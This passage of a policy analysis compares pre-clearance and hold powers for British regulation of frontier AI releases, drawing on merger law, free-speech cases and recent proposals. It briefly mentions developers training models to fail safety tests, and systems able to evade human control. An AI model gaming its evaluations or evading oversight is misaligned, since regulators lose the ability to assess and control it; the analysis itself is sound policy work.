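Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus came 71 days late, though European developers could use the model through its API as soon as Americans could. Meta had the worst record of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

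The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 cases seem to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. Data protection law was the main obstacle, particularly its rules on training with personal data. It affected image, audio and live video features more than text.

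These percentages don't measure the cost of pre-clearance or of a hold power. Data protection law let companies launch without asking permission, and they sometimes chose to wait until they felt sure they were complying. Pre-clearance would make a company wait even if it had no doubts, while a hold power would let it launch despite its doubts unless officials ordered it not to. The percentages also combine models that launched late with models that never launched, so they can't show how many days users lost, and they cover only four very large American companies.

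The EU's AI Act is a closer parallel because it lets the Commission restrict a model. GovAI found no strong evidence that the act had delayed any release. But the duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study had ended. According to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026), the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

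Even so, the difference between 11% and 7% is informative because Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks the EU lost more models because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. A British hold power could likewise delay models that officials never held, if developers couldn't predict what would trigger an order. A pre-clearance office that published clear guidance and answered quickly might cause little delay beyond the statutory wait.

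Delays have generally become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, every model that the four companies released publicly in the United States reached Britain and the EU on time. Several others, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, still wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

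### Would developers leave?

In her Doha speech, Metreweli called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models, including open-weight ones, before the models go on sale. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day, 6 December, Reynolds told the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty. He feared that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reports that he described much of the race as a contest between the United States and China, and said that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

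Pre-clearance and hold powers are both meant to control which models people in Britain can use. A country can do that without having any leading developers of its own, as it does with imported medicines. Reynolds is right that a British law would not slow development in California or Hangzhou, but neither design depends on slowing it.

His warning about access is more serious, though lost sales during a review would not normally make a large company leave. If Heron would earn £1 million a day in Britain, a 30-day wait would cost its developer at most £30 million, whereas staying away for a year would cost £365 million. There are at least three other plausible reasons for a large developer to leave.

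An overseas developer might not want to give its model and test results to the UK government. Pre-clearance would require this for every covered model, while a hold power would require it mainly for models that officials called in. The developer might also worry that other countries would copy the UK. If twenty countries required pre-clearance, it could have to complete twenty sets of tests before every launch. With hold powers, it would usually only have to file a short notice in each country.

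The third reason is pressure from Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI even though Britain had no AI statute to object to, so relying on goodwill had not secured access either. If Britain had required clearance, a company that complied with the request could not have launched there until the dispute ended. Under a hold power, the company could have sent its notice, launched when the notice period ended and argued about documents later. Pre-clearance would therefore put Britain's supply of models at greater risk in a dispute between the two governments, but it would also give developers a much stronger reason to ask Washington to back down.

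Reynolds's argument therefore applies to both designs, but more strongly to pre-clearance. It is weakest against a hold power that officials seldom use. If officials held several leading models in one year, developers might begin to treat Britain as a country where releases need permission.

Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Narayan, the AI minister, has called that access "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. The Tony Blair Institute supports a narrow law on frontier AI safety but thinks AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

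This worry is most serious for a hold power with no notification duty, since officials would then depend on information that developers could safely withhold. Pre-clearance would guarantee that officials saw every covered model whose developer wanted to sell it in Britain. But it could not replace everything AISI gets from goodwill, such as an early look at an unfinished model or a frank conversation with the engineers who built it. Neither design could give AISI access to a model that its developer had decided not to offer in Britain, even though criminals elsewhere might use that model against British targets.

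Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is clearly right about the law, and the government's October clause on inspecting and testing AI companies, as Smith reads it, is based on much the same view. If any testing law would endanger Britain's access to AI models, this clause probably would too, unless ministers expect to use it very sparingly.

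Byrne's reply supports both designs equally, because each is a condition of sale. But it works only if developers want British customers enough to accept the condition, and it is weaker for open-weight models, which British companies can download from abroad without buying anything. The committee itself says that such models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control, and that Chinese developers are releasing more of them. If pre-clearance kept some American models out, British businesses might switch to Chinese ones that no British official had tested. A law could then reduce the number of dangerous models sold in Britain without making the models used there any safer.

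### Smaller developers

Preparing an application costs about the same however much a company sells. If testing, documents and legal advice for one application cost £2 million, that would be a heavier burden for a small company that earns £10,000 a day in Britain than for Heron's developer.

| | Heron's developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| British revenue in a year | £365 million | £3.65 million |
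| Revenue lost in a 30-day wait | £30 million (8%) | £300,000 (8%) |
| Cost of the application | £2 million (0.5%) | £2 million (55%) |

The wait costs both companies the same share of revenue, but the application costs the small one a share a hundred times larger. The small company might reasonably skip Britain, or launch there only after a model had succeeded elsewhere. Large developers would then face less competition for British customers.

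A high compute threshold would spare most small companies, because anyone who can pay for 10^26 operations can probably afford the application. The companies most at risk are those that modify someone else's large model, and foreign developers with only a few British customers. GovAI suggests that delays may have fallen partly because big companies now have mature compliance departments, which smaller firms often lack. However, Meta had more delays than its rivals despite its size.

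Under a hold power, the small company would normally pay only for a notice. If officials called in one model in eight and a review cost the developer £2 million, the expected cost would be £250,000 per model, or about 7% of the company's British revenue, compared with 55% if every model were reviewed. Google could treat an occasional review as a normal business expense, but a start-up with one product would have to pay the full £2 million if that product were called in, and might run out of money during the review.

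Under either design, Parliament could reduce the imbalance by having the regulator run and pay for tests on small companies' models and recover the money from large developers through fees based on revenue. That would not help British start-ups that build products on other companies' models. They would file nothing themselves, but while the regulator reviewed a new model, their American competitors could already be selling products built on it.

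## Which design lets developers know where they stand?

A developer can plan for a 30-day wait or a £2 million application if it knows about them early enough, but planning is much harder when it can't predict how the law will affect its model. Before committing money to a British launch, a developer needs to know whether the law covers its model, what it must show, when it will get a decision, and whether officials can reopen that decision.

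Under pre-clearance, every developer gets a decision by a known date, so people often call it the more certain design. Knowing the date is valuable, but it does not let a developer predict the decision.

### Whether the law applies

Under pre-clearance with a compute threshold, Heron's developer can work out before training starts that it will need permission. Under a hold power, it can't be as sure whether officials will intervene, because they might choose any model that meets a general test of danger. Most developers could still safely assume that officials would leave them alone. A developer is worst off if it checks a published threshold, finds that its model falls below it, and then receives an order anyway. Something similar happened to Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines.

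In September 2020 Illumina announced that it would buy Grail, another American company, which develops blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no turnover, so the deal fell below the merger notification thresholds of the EU and its member states, and the companies did not notify it. But Grail's rivals needed Illumina's machines to develop their own tests, and the European Commission received a complaint that the merger would let Illumina cut them off.

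The Commission turned to Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer a merger to it. Until then, according to Milbank, a law firm, it had accepted referrals only from countries that could review the deal under their own law or had no merger law. On 31 March 2021 it published guidance saying that it would also accept referrals of deals below a country's own thresholds. On 11 March it had already told Illumina and Grail about a request from France, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022). The Commission accepted the case on 19 April. Illumina sued, complaining that this was seven months after it had announced the deal.

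The referral brought the deal under the EU's automatic bar on closing before clearance. Illumina closed the $8 billion purchase in August 2021 anyway, knowing that the Commission had opened an in-depth investigation. In Chemistry World's *EU and US competition authorities object to firms completing merger without approval*, a competition lawyer said Illumina had chosen to risk a huge fine rather than pay a breakup fee, the sum it would owe if the deal fell through.

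The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's power to review Illumina's merger with Grail in July 2022, and the Commission prohibited the merger that September. In July 2023, the Commission fined Illumina €432 million for closing the deal early. This was 10% of the company's worldwide revenue and the legal maximum, according to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun jumping fine*. The Commission also fined Grail a symbolic €1,000 and ordered Illumina to give Grail up, which it did in June 2024 at a significant loss. American authorities had also opposed the deal.

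On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission never had the power to review the merger. Macfarlanes' *Illumina/Grail* notes that the wording of Article 22 could cover any merger, but the judges also examined its history and purpose. They found that legislators had meant it mainly for countries without merger laws, not to fill gaps left by the turnover thresholds. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) explains that the thresholds are an important guarantee of foreseeability, because companies must be able to tell easily whether a deal needs review and by which authority.

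According to McNelis, Crofts and Hirst (2024), in *Illumina’s EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers’ rights*, the judges also listed three lawful ways to catch deals that fall below the merger thresholds: the EU could lower its thresholds through a simplified procedure, member states could lower theirs, or national authorities could use the law on abuse of a dominant position. The Commission disliked all three. Lower thresholds would subject many harmless deals to review to catch a few harmful ones, which is also the usual objection to pre-clearance for AI.

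The €432 million fine lapsed with the judgment, and the Commission withdrew its later decisions in the case, according to EU Reporter's *Commission withdraws several decisions in the Illumina/GRAIL case*. Grail sued the Commission for damages in April 2026, according to Crofts's *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal* (2026). The company is seeking €33 million plus interest, according to MLex's *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal*.

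The Commission lost because it had read a wide power into a law that did not clearly grant it, so the judgment does not make all discretion unlawful. When the court ruled, eight EU countries, including Italy and Ireland, already had laws that expressly let their authorities call in small mergers, as McNelis and colleagues noted. By June 2026 the number had risen to nine, and another 12 countries were due to get such a power, according to *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026). The official, Geoffrey Gray of Ireland's merger authority, called these powers "pro-business" because countries had introduced them while raising their ordinary thresholds. He expected about half of the usual notifications in Ireland to disappear. Nearly every country except Italy had called in only one merger.

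Companies may still find an express power unpredictable. Italy called in Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an AI start-up, and referred it to the European Commission in 2024. Nvidia asked the General Court to annul the referral, objecting to Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers", according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025). The court heard the case in March 2026 and had not ruled by mid-June.

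Italy's power applies only if the companies exceed one of the two national turnover thresholds or have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, according to Covington, another law firm. The deal must also pose a concrete risk to competition, and the authority must act within six months of closing. A company can check the turnover figures and the date, but it has to guess how officials will judge the risk.

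A British AI statute should therefore state whether officials may hold models below the notification threshold. Suppose they want to hold Egret, the small model that another company trained on Heron's answers. If the statute clearly allows this, Egret's developer has had fair warning, even if it thought a hold unlikely. If the statute is unclear, a court might accept that Egret is dangerous but still rule that officials had no power to hold it.

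### When the answer comes

With a statutory deadline, the developer knows the latest date for a decision, as long as officials can't delay the start of the review or keep stopping the clock. McNelis and colleagues report that the judges in the Illumina case said limits on the length of an investigation help give companies legal certainty.

A hold power with a notice period also gives the developer a date, which is 1 May in Heron's case, but it doesn't give the developer a decision. The developer can't tell whether officials examined Heron and found nothing wrong or never examined it at all. That matters to a bank that is about to build its customer service on Heron and wants to know whether the government might soon take it away.

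The law also has to define when the time limit starts. Nvidia's other complaint is that Italy sent its request too late, so even a fixed time limit can lead to years of litigation. For AI, the period should run from the day the regulator receives a notice containing a specified set of documents. Starting it when officials "become aware" of a model would invite disputes about when they learned of it.

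### What the developer must show

Under pre-clearance, developers are often least certain about the safety standard. A statute might state precisely which models need permission and when officials must decide, but give "unacceptable risk" as the only test for refusal. Heron's developer would then know in January that it had to apply and that a decision was due by 1 May, but still have no idea on 30 April whether officials would refuse.

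In *Rules versus Standards*, the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) studied when it is worth making a law more precise. He distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, lawmakers decide beforehand what people may do. With a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, a court or an official decides what it requires after someone has acted. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to do the research first. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to guess what they mean and officials must interpret them in each case.

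So a rule is a better investment when many similar cases will arise. Suppose a precise safety rule for AI would cost £20 million to develop and £200,000 per model to apply, while a general standard would cost £2 million to write and £1 million per model to apply. Each would last two years before better models made it obsolete. The costs are invented, and the numbers of reviews come from the earlier example of 40 releases a year.

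| Reviews in two years | Cost of the precise rule | Cost of the general standard |
|---|---|---|
| 80, under pre-clearance | £36 million | £82 million |
| 10, under a hold power | £22 million | £12 million |

A precise rule becomes cheaper than a general standard from the 23rd review onwards. On these figures, Parliament should write a precise rule under pre-clearance but rely on a general standard under a hold power. If models changed so quickly that the rule lasted only six months, pre-clearance would use it for just 20 reviews, and the standard would be slightly cheaper.

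The table also leaves out developers that officials never call in. Under a hold power, the developers of the other 70 models still have to consider whether an order is likely. If each spent £200,000 on advice about the general standard, the cost of the hold power would rise to £26 million, more than the cost of a rule clear enough that developers need no such advice. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what a law requires when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. Some expensive work on definitions may therefore be justified even if officials seldom use the hold power.

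Kaplow recognises that precision can make the law worse in other ways, because a precise rule may cover harmless cases and miss harmful ones. Suppose officials had to refuse any model that could complete a simulated attack on a hospital network without help. The rule would deny the model to hospitals' own security teams, and it would allow a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing toxins. Developers might also train their models to fail the test. A regulator could publish several tests with passing scores and keep limited discretion for dangers the tests don't cover, but developers would be certain only about the listed dangers.

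The choice between a rule and a standard is separate from the choice between pre-clearance and a hold power. Parliament could give officials discretion to hold a model, but only if it failed a published test. It could also require clearance for every model under a standard so vague that nobody could predict the result. Heron's developer would probably find the first law easier to plan around.

Pre-clearance gives more developers a formal answer, but a developer with a safe model might have a better chance of launching on time under a hold power. In the earlier example, such a developer had a 10% chance of a wrongful hold under pre-clearance and a 1% chance under a hold power.

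Pre-clearance does have an advantage over time, because forty decisions a year would show developers what "unacceptable risk" meant much faster than five would, provided that the regulator published its reasons for refusals as well as approvals. China's published list names only the services that passed, so a new applicant can learn little from it about why others had to revise their models. Past decisions also become less useful as models improve. A clearance from 2027 might give developers very little guidance on a 2029 model that can do things no earlier model could.

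### What clearance protects against

If officials cleared Heron, they could not fine its developer for launching without permission. But clearance would not normally stop a customer from suing over harm Heron caused, or stop the data protection regulator from investigating how the company trained it. Parliament would have to grant such immunity expressly, which would be hard to justify while tests remain unreliable.

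Developers probably care most about whether officials can change their minds. Merger laws differ a great deal on this.

| Position of the company | Can officials reopen the matter? |
|---|---|
| The European Commission has cleared its merger | Mainly if it gave false information or broke its commitments |
| Its American waiting period has expired | Yes, at any time, by going to court |
| It closed a British merger publicly more than four months ago | Generally not |

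When American officials end the waiting period for a merger early, they publish a notice that they do not intend to act within that period, according to the U.S. Code. The notice does not rule out action later. The Federal Trade Commission examined Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it go ahead, then sued in 2020 to undo it. The company won at trial in November 2025.

The British rule shows that a regime without compulsory clearance can still give companies a final answer, even on a merger that the Competition and Markets Authority never reviewed. A company that waits without notifying the authority can end up better protected against a later challenge than an American company that filed all its papers.

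A four-month limit would be unwise for AI models, because users may discover a new danger in the fifth month. Parliament could instead bar officials from holding a released model on evidence they had already reviewed. If they had seen Heron's test results and let it launch, they could hold it later only on new evidence, such as a jailbreak or a change to the model. They could then stop future sales but not punish the developer for earlier lawful sales. Anthropic had no such protection in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, even though government testers had examined its safeguards beforehand.

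The same limit could apply under both designs, but under a hold power the regulator would also have to record which evidence it had examined, or nobody could tell what was new. A short letter confirming that officials had read the file and did not intend to hold the model would help. Developers could show it to customers, and officials could still act on later discoveries.

### Making discretion predictable

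Officials with a hold power should publish when they would use it. Developers who weren't briefed on the American framework of August 2026 can't use it for guidance, because the US government has refused to release it. In the UK, published guidance would carry legal weight, because courts generally expect public bodies to follow their own published policies unless they have a good reason not to. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the Home Office for detaining foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one.

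An order should also state what would end it. Suppose officials hold Heron on 29 April because testers using ordinary customer accounts obtained working attack code in nine of 20 tests. The order could state that officials will lift the hold if testers obtain such code in no more than one of 20 repeat tests. If the developer installs a new filter and passes on 6 May, the law should require officials to lift the order within a couple of days. Without that duty, they might start looking for another reason to continue it. If they found a serious new danger during the repeat tests, they could make a new order with its own reasons.

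Demands for information need a check too, since a regulator can delay a launch by asking for more documents. Under the American merger statute, each agency must appoint a senior official, not directly responsible for the case, to hear complaints that a request is duplicative or unduly burdensome. A British regulator could easily copy this, and it would be much quicker than going to court.

A company also needs its appeal decided while winning is still useful. The Court of Justice annulled the European Commission's decision to review Illumina's takeover of Grail more than three years after it was made, and by then Illumina had already given up Grail. In principle, an appeal to that court does not suspend the ruling being challenged. An AI model might be obsolete after six months, so an appeal that took as long would be of almost no use to its developer.

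### Safeguards from American free speech law

American courts have long limited prior restraints, which are official bans on speech before it is published. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing model weights should include the protections of the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The First Amendment does not bind the UK, but the European Convention on Human Rights applies there through the Human Rights Act. The Convention permits prior restraints on expression but requires courts to examine them very carefully. Parliament could still adopt the American safeguards as a practical design, whatever the legal status of weights.

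The main ones come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1965. Ronald Freedman had shown a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the state's procedure gave cinemas too little protection. An exhibitor who disagreed with the censors had to start a court case, could not show the film in the meantime and had no assurance of a prompt ruling. In an earlier Maryland case, the first ruling took four months and the final one six.

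The court required the censor to go to court and prove that the film was unlawful. That court had to reach a final decision promptly, and any ban before its ruling could last only for a short, specified period and had to preserve the existing situation. The judges worried that officials whose job is to censor may care less about free expression than an independent court would.

A British hold power could follow the same steps. Officials could hold Heron on their own authority from 1 May to 8 May. To extend the hold, they would have to apply to a judge by 8 May and prove that the statutory test was met, and the judge would have to rule by 22 May. If officials missed their deadline, the hold would lapse. The developer would know that the hold could not last more than three weeks without a court's agreement. Under the product safety regulations, by contrast, the company has to start the case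 and show that it broke no rule.

Whether AI companies need this much help is debatable. In a 1990 case about licences for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, the US Supreme Court's leading opinion kept the requirements for a time limit and prompt access to a court, but did not require the city to start the case or carry the burden of proof. It reasoned that an applicant whose whole business depends on a licence has every incentive to sue. Large AI developers have the money and the incentive to sue, but Anthropic negotiated in June 2026 rather than challenge the American order. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may put up with an unlawful hold if suing would make its next launch harder. Requiring officials to go to court would protect such a company without requiring it to sue.

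If officials carry the burden of proof, a model with inconclusive test results launches, which may be tolerable when the developer can still withdraw it. For an open-weight release, Parliament might keep the hold in place until the judge rules, even if that takes longer than two weeks. The developer would lose its guaranteed date, but a model that can't be withdrawn would not be released just because the court missed a deadline.

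## Can the two designs be combined?

A law would combine pre-clearance with a hold power if it kept an open-weight model back until a judge ruled but let hosted models launch when officials missed a deadline. Parliament could also combine them by making every developer wait a few days, requiring permission only for certain releases or developers, or turning a temporary hold into a ban if the developer can't answer officials' doubts.

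The earlier example of 40 releases a year, two of them dangerous, gives a rough idea of what each combination would do. These figures rest on extra assumptions, which are invented, like the original ones.

| Per year | Dangerous models released | Safe models wrongly held | Model-days of review delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-clearance for all | 0.4 | 3.8 | 1,200 |
| Hold power with no notification duty | 1.04 | 0.38 | 150 |
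| Ten-day wait with call-in | 0.56 | 0.38 | 568 |
| Pre-clearance for open weights, hold power for the rest | 0.56 | 1.2 | 411 |
| Pre-clearance for first models, notification for the rest | 0.53 | 1.1 | 374 |
| Hold that becomes a ban | 0.86 | 1.9 | 150, plus the bans |

### A short wait for every model

The developer of a covered model would file a notice and then wait ten days. If officials did nothing in that time, the developer could launch. If they called the model in, the bar on launching would continue through a 30-day review. The waiting period for US mergers works in much the same way, except that officials who still object at the end have to go to court to block the merger.

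Under an ordinary hold power, officials must have grounds by launch day to suspect that Heron is dangerous. With the wait, they need only a reason to examine it, such as a sharp rise in its hacking scores or a test that the developer skipped. Ten days is too short to evaluate a frontier model, but it should be enough to read the file and decide whether the model needs evaluating.

The improvement on a plain hold power comes from the compulsory notices, as in the earlier example. The ten-day waits account for 400 of the 568 model-days of delay, and many developers could spend those days preparing for launch anyway.

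A dangerous model would still launch if officials read its file and saw nothing concerning. They would be relying on the developer's account, and a developer can't report a dangerous ability it hasn't discovered. Under pre-clearance, testers would at least examine every covered model.

Officials might also call in far more models than Parliament intended, since few people would blame them for asking for another month. If they called in all 40, the scheme would become pre-clearance with ten extra days at the start, and the total delay would reach 1,600 model-days. Requiring officials to give a written reason for each call-in would discourage this. A cap on the number of reviews would be riskier, because a developer with something to hide could file after the regulator had reached its limit.

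### Permission where a mistake is permanent

Parliament could require clearance only for open-weight releases, which nobody can recall, and for models above a high capability threshold. All other releases would need no clearance but would be subject to a hold power.

Suppose ten of the 40 releases are open-weight and one of the two dangerous models is among them. On the earlier figures, the hold power alone would miss that model 68% of the time, while pre-clearance would miss it only 20% of the time. That difference accounts for the whole improvement in the table, and 30 of the 40 developers would have no automatic wait.

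The rule would also encourage developers to release models in stages. Heron's developer could launch a hosted version on 1 May and apply in September to publish the weights. Officials would then have four months of evidence about how customers had misused the model, and they might learn more from it than from any test before launch. The developer would keep earning money from the hosted version while it waited.

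The capability line is the weaker half of the scheme because it relies on tests of hacking or biology capabilities that the company may run half-heartedly, while it is easy to establish whether a company is publishing weights. Weights published abroad are also a problem. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that American export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In Britain, those would probably be the cloud companies and software firms that run open models for paying customers. A clearance rule could bind these companies, but it would do little to stop someone from running downloaded weights on their own powerful computer.

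The National Security and Investment Act 2021 already divides company takeovers in roughly this way. A buyer that takes more than 25% of a company in a listed sensitive sector, such as defence, energy or AI, needs the government's clearance first, and the deal is void without it. In other sectors the parties can complete a deal without asking, but a minister can call it in for review within six months of learning about it and no later than five years after completion. In the year to March 2025 the government received 1,143 notifications, called in 56 deals and made 17 final orders, so most companies that had to ask permission got it without an in-depth review. The act concerns ownership, so ministers can use it to stop a foreign company from buying a British AI developer but not to stop that developer from releasing a model.

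### Permission for a newcomer's first model

A regulator knows least about a company that has never released a covered model. Parliament could require clearance for that first release, then let the company launch later models after notifying officials. The first review would show officials how the company tests its models, protects its weights and responds to difficult questions.

Most of this mixture's benefit in the table comes from the notification duty. Suppose eight of the 40 releases are first models and are as likely to be dangerous as the others. Notification for every model, without any pre-clearance, would miss 0.56 dangerous models a year. Adding pre-clearance for first models would reduce that to 0.53, or about one fewer dangerous release every 30 years, but would cause roughly two more wrongful holds every three years.

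The most worrying new abilities tend to appear in models from companies with a long record, although some newcomers' models may be unusually dangerous. This makes clearance for first models less useful. It would not have applied to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, which the US government held back in June 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both been releasing models for years.

A company could also submit a weak model first and launch a powerful one a month later, or buy a small firm that already had clearance. Parliament could close the gap by requiring a new application whenever a model was much more capable than any of the company's cleared models. The law would then depend mostly on a capability threshold rather than the company's history.

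The scheme would also be hard on start-ups. They would pay for a full application, while their largest rivals, which officials may already be inclined to trust, would only send in notices.

### A hold that turns into a ban

Under an ordinary hold power with a time limit, a developer can gain by saying little, because the hold ends and the model launches if officials can't prove their case in 30 days. Parliament could instead put the burden of proof on the developer. Officials would hold a model on reasonable suspicion, and the hold would become a ban unless the developer supplied convincing evidence of safety within the 30 days.

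The developer would then have a strong reason to share test results, and a suspect model would stay off the market if the evidence was inconclusive. Models not under suspicion would launch as usual, so the rule would not cause the general ban that ControlAI's burden of proof might.

In the table, this scheme uses the strict standard from earlier, under which reviews stop 95% of dangerous models but also half of the safe ones. Of the 0.86 dangerous models that get through each year, 0.8 are models that officials never reviewed. A notification duty would therefore help more than a stricter standard, reducing the total to 0.29. Pre-clearance under the same strict standard would miss even fewer dangerous models but would cause ten times as many wrongful holds.

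This scheme's 1.9 wrongful holds a year would be much worse for developers than the others in the table, because they might never end. A developer can't prove that nobody will ever misuse its model. Unless each order stated what evidence would end it, officials could turn a suspicion into a permanent ban by remaining unconvinced.

### What two parliamentary committees want

*Guardrails for growth*, by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has separate sections on safety evidence before release, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for irreversible release. These could be combined into a mixed regime. The stronger safeguards suggest stricter treatment of open weights, which would fit a scheme that required permission to release them and used a hold power for other releases.

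The evidence requirement could lead to very different laws, depending on what happens if the developer of Heron files no report or an unconvincing one. If launching Heron would then be illegal, Britain would effectively have pre-clearance. If officials would only gain a reason to issue a stop order, the law would be closer to the hold that turns into a ban. A bill would have to specify which consequence applies, because the committee's summary does not.

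The committee also wants a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Under such a duty, a company that launched Heron despite knowing of a serious danger could be breaking the law even if nobody in government had started reviewing it. The committee thinks Britain may need this duty alongside targeted legislation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, because none of them is enough alone.

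Ministers' main objection is that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passes a law. Besides making an argument about public trust, the committee replies that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking that systems are safe. This does little to answer the ministers' objection, since a British testing industry would also need access to the models.

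The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) starts from harms that AI already causes, including sexualised deepfakes and unfair profiling of prisoners. The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, while low-risk uses such as shopping would face lighter rules, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. The regulator could also pull systems off the market. This proposal again combines pre-clearance above a threshold with intervention below it, but the threshold is based on risk to human rights rather than computing power or hacking ability.

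That line is difficult to apply to the release of a general-purpose model. When Heron launches, someone might use it to plan a party, or an employer might use it to pick staff to dismiss. The risk to rights depends largely on the customer, so prior approval would often make more sense for a particular use than for the model itself. The committee objects that this lets developers off too lightly, because they shape the systems and can often pass liability to customers who have less power to prevent harm. It therefore wants due diligence duties on developers as well. Those duties deal well with responsibility, but they don't settle whether a regulator should clear a model whose uses nobody knows yet.

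The communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that their powers cover how AI is used and that neither can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, Computer Weekly reported. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which also do great good and great damage and have their own regulator.

The committee goes beyond pre-clearance for the most powerful systems. It would prohibit developing or providing those "which risk causing widespread and very serious harm", including systems able to evade human control. Breese reported that Narayan told the Labour conference Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it. Unlike that supposed ban, the committee's would also apply to foreign companies offering such systems to British customers.

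The government had two months to answer the September report. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Amodei's speed limit

A regulator that controls only releases may act too late, because developers use their newest models internally before release, and increasingly use them to build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes American legislation to slow this down. His five principles are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of frontier development, including a power to block risky training.

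Under the speed limit, a company would automatically have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. If Heron finished training on 1 March, that work could not start until between 30 April and 30 May. Outside testers could use the wait to look for dangers that also matter to the public release, so one examination might serve both purposes.

The wait does not by itself stop a company from selling the model, so a developer that can't use Heron for research for three months might hurry to sell it instead. If Britain copied the speed limit, it would still need a hold power or some other check on the launch.

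Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

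Anthropic answers the charge of capture partly through its own conduct. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next. That is some evidence of good faith, since rivals have not had to do the same. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law, and notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors evidently did not expect the restraint to be very expensive. The charge would be stronger if the rules favoured Anthropic over other large developers, but a wait that grows with a model's capability would probably burden the leading company most.

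Andy Burnham has proposed ideas similar to parts of the plan. On the day Amodei published his essay, Burnham told MPs that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and intervene", and that independent experts might work inside AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also read from a letter in which AISI warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants developers to concentrate models in the hands of "good actors", which would suit a staged release. But he offered these principles as the start of an international conversation, and they do not give any British official the power to intervene.

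### Anthropic's court test and the senators' draft

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, with penalties that depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's framework would also require independent safety tests and let the government delay a launch. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI accelerating AI development.

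Anthropic's (2026) framework would apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that the revenue tests in California and New York miss, but not a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply.

Anthropic published the framework on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw Fable 5. The bill it later circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, was much more cautious about government power. According to The Next Web, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence.

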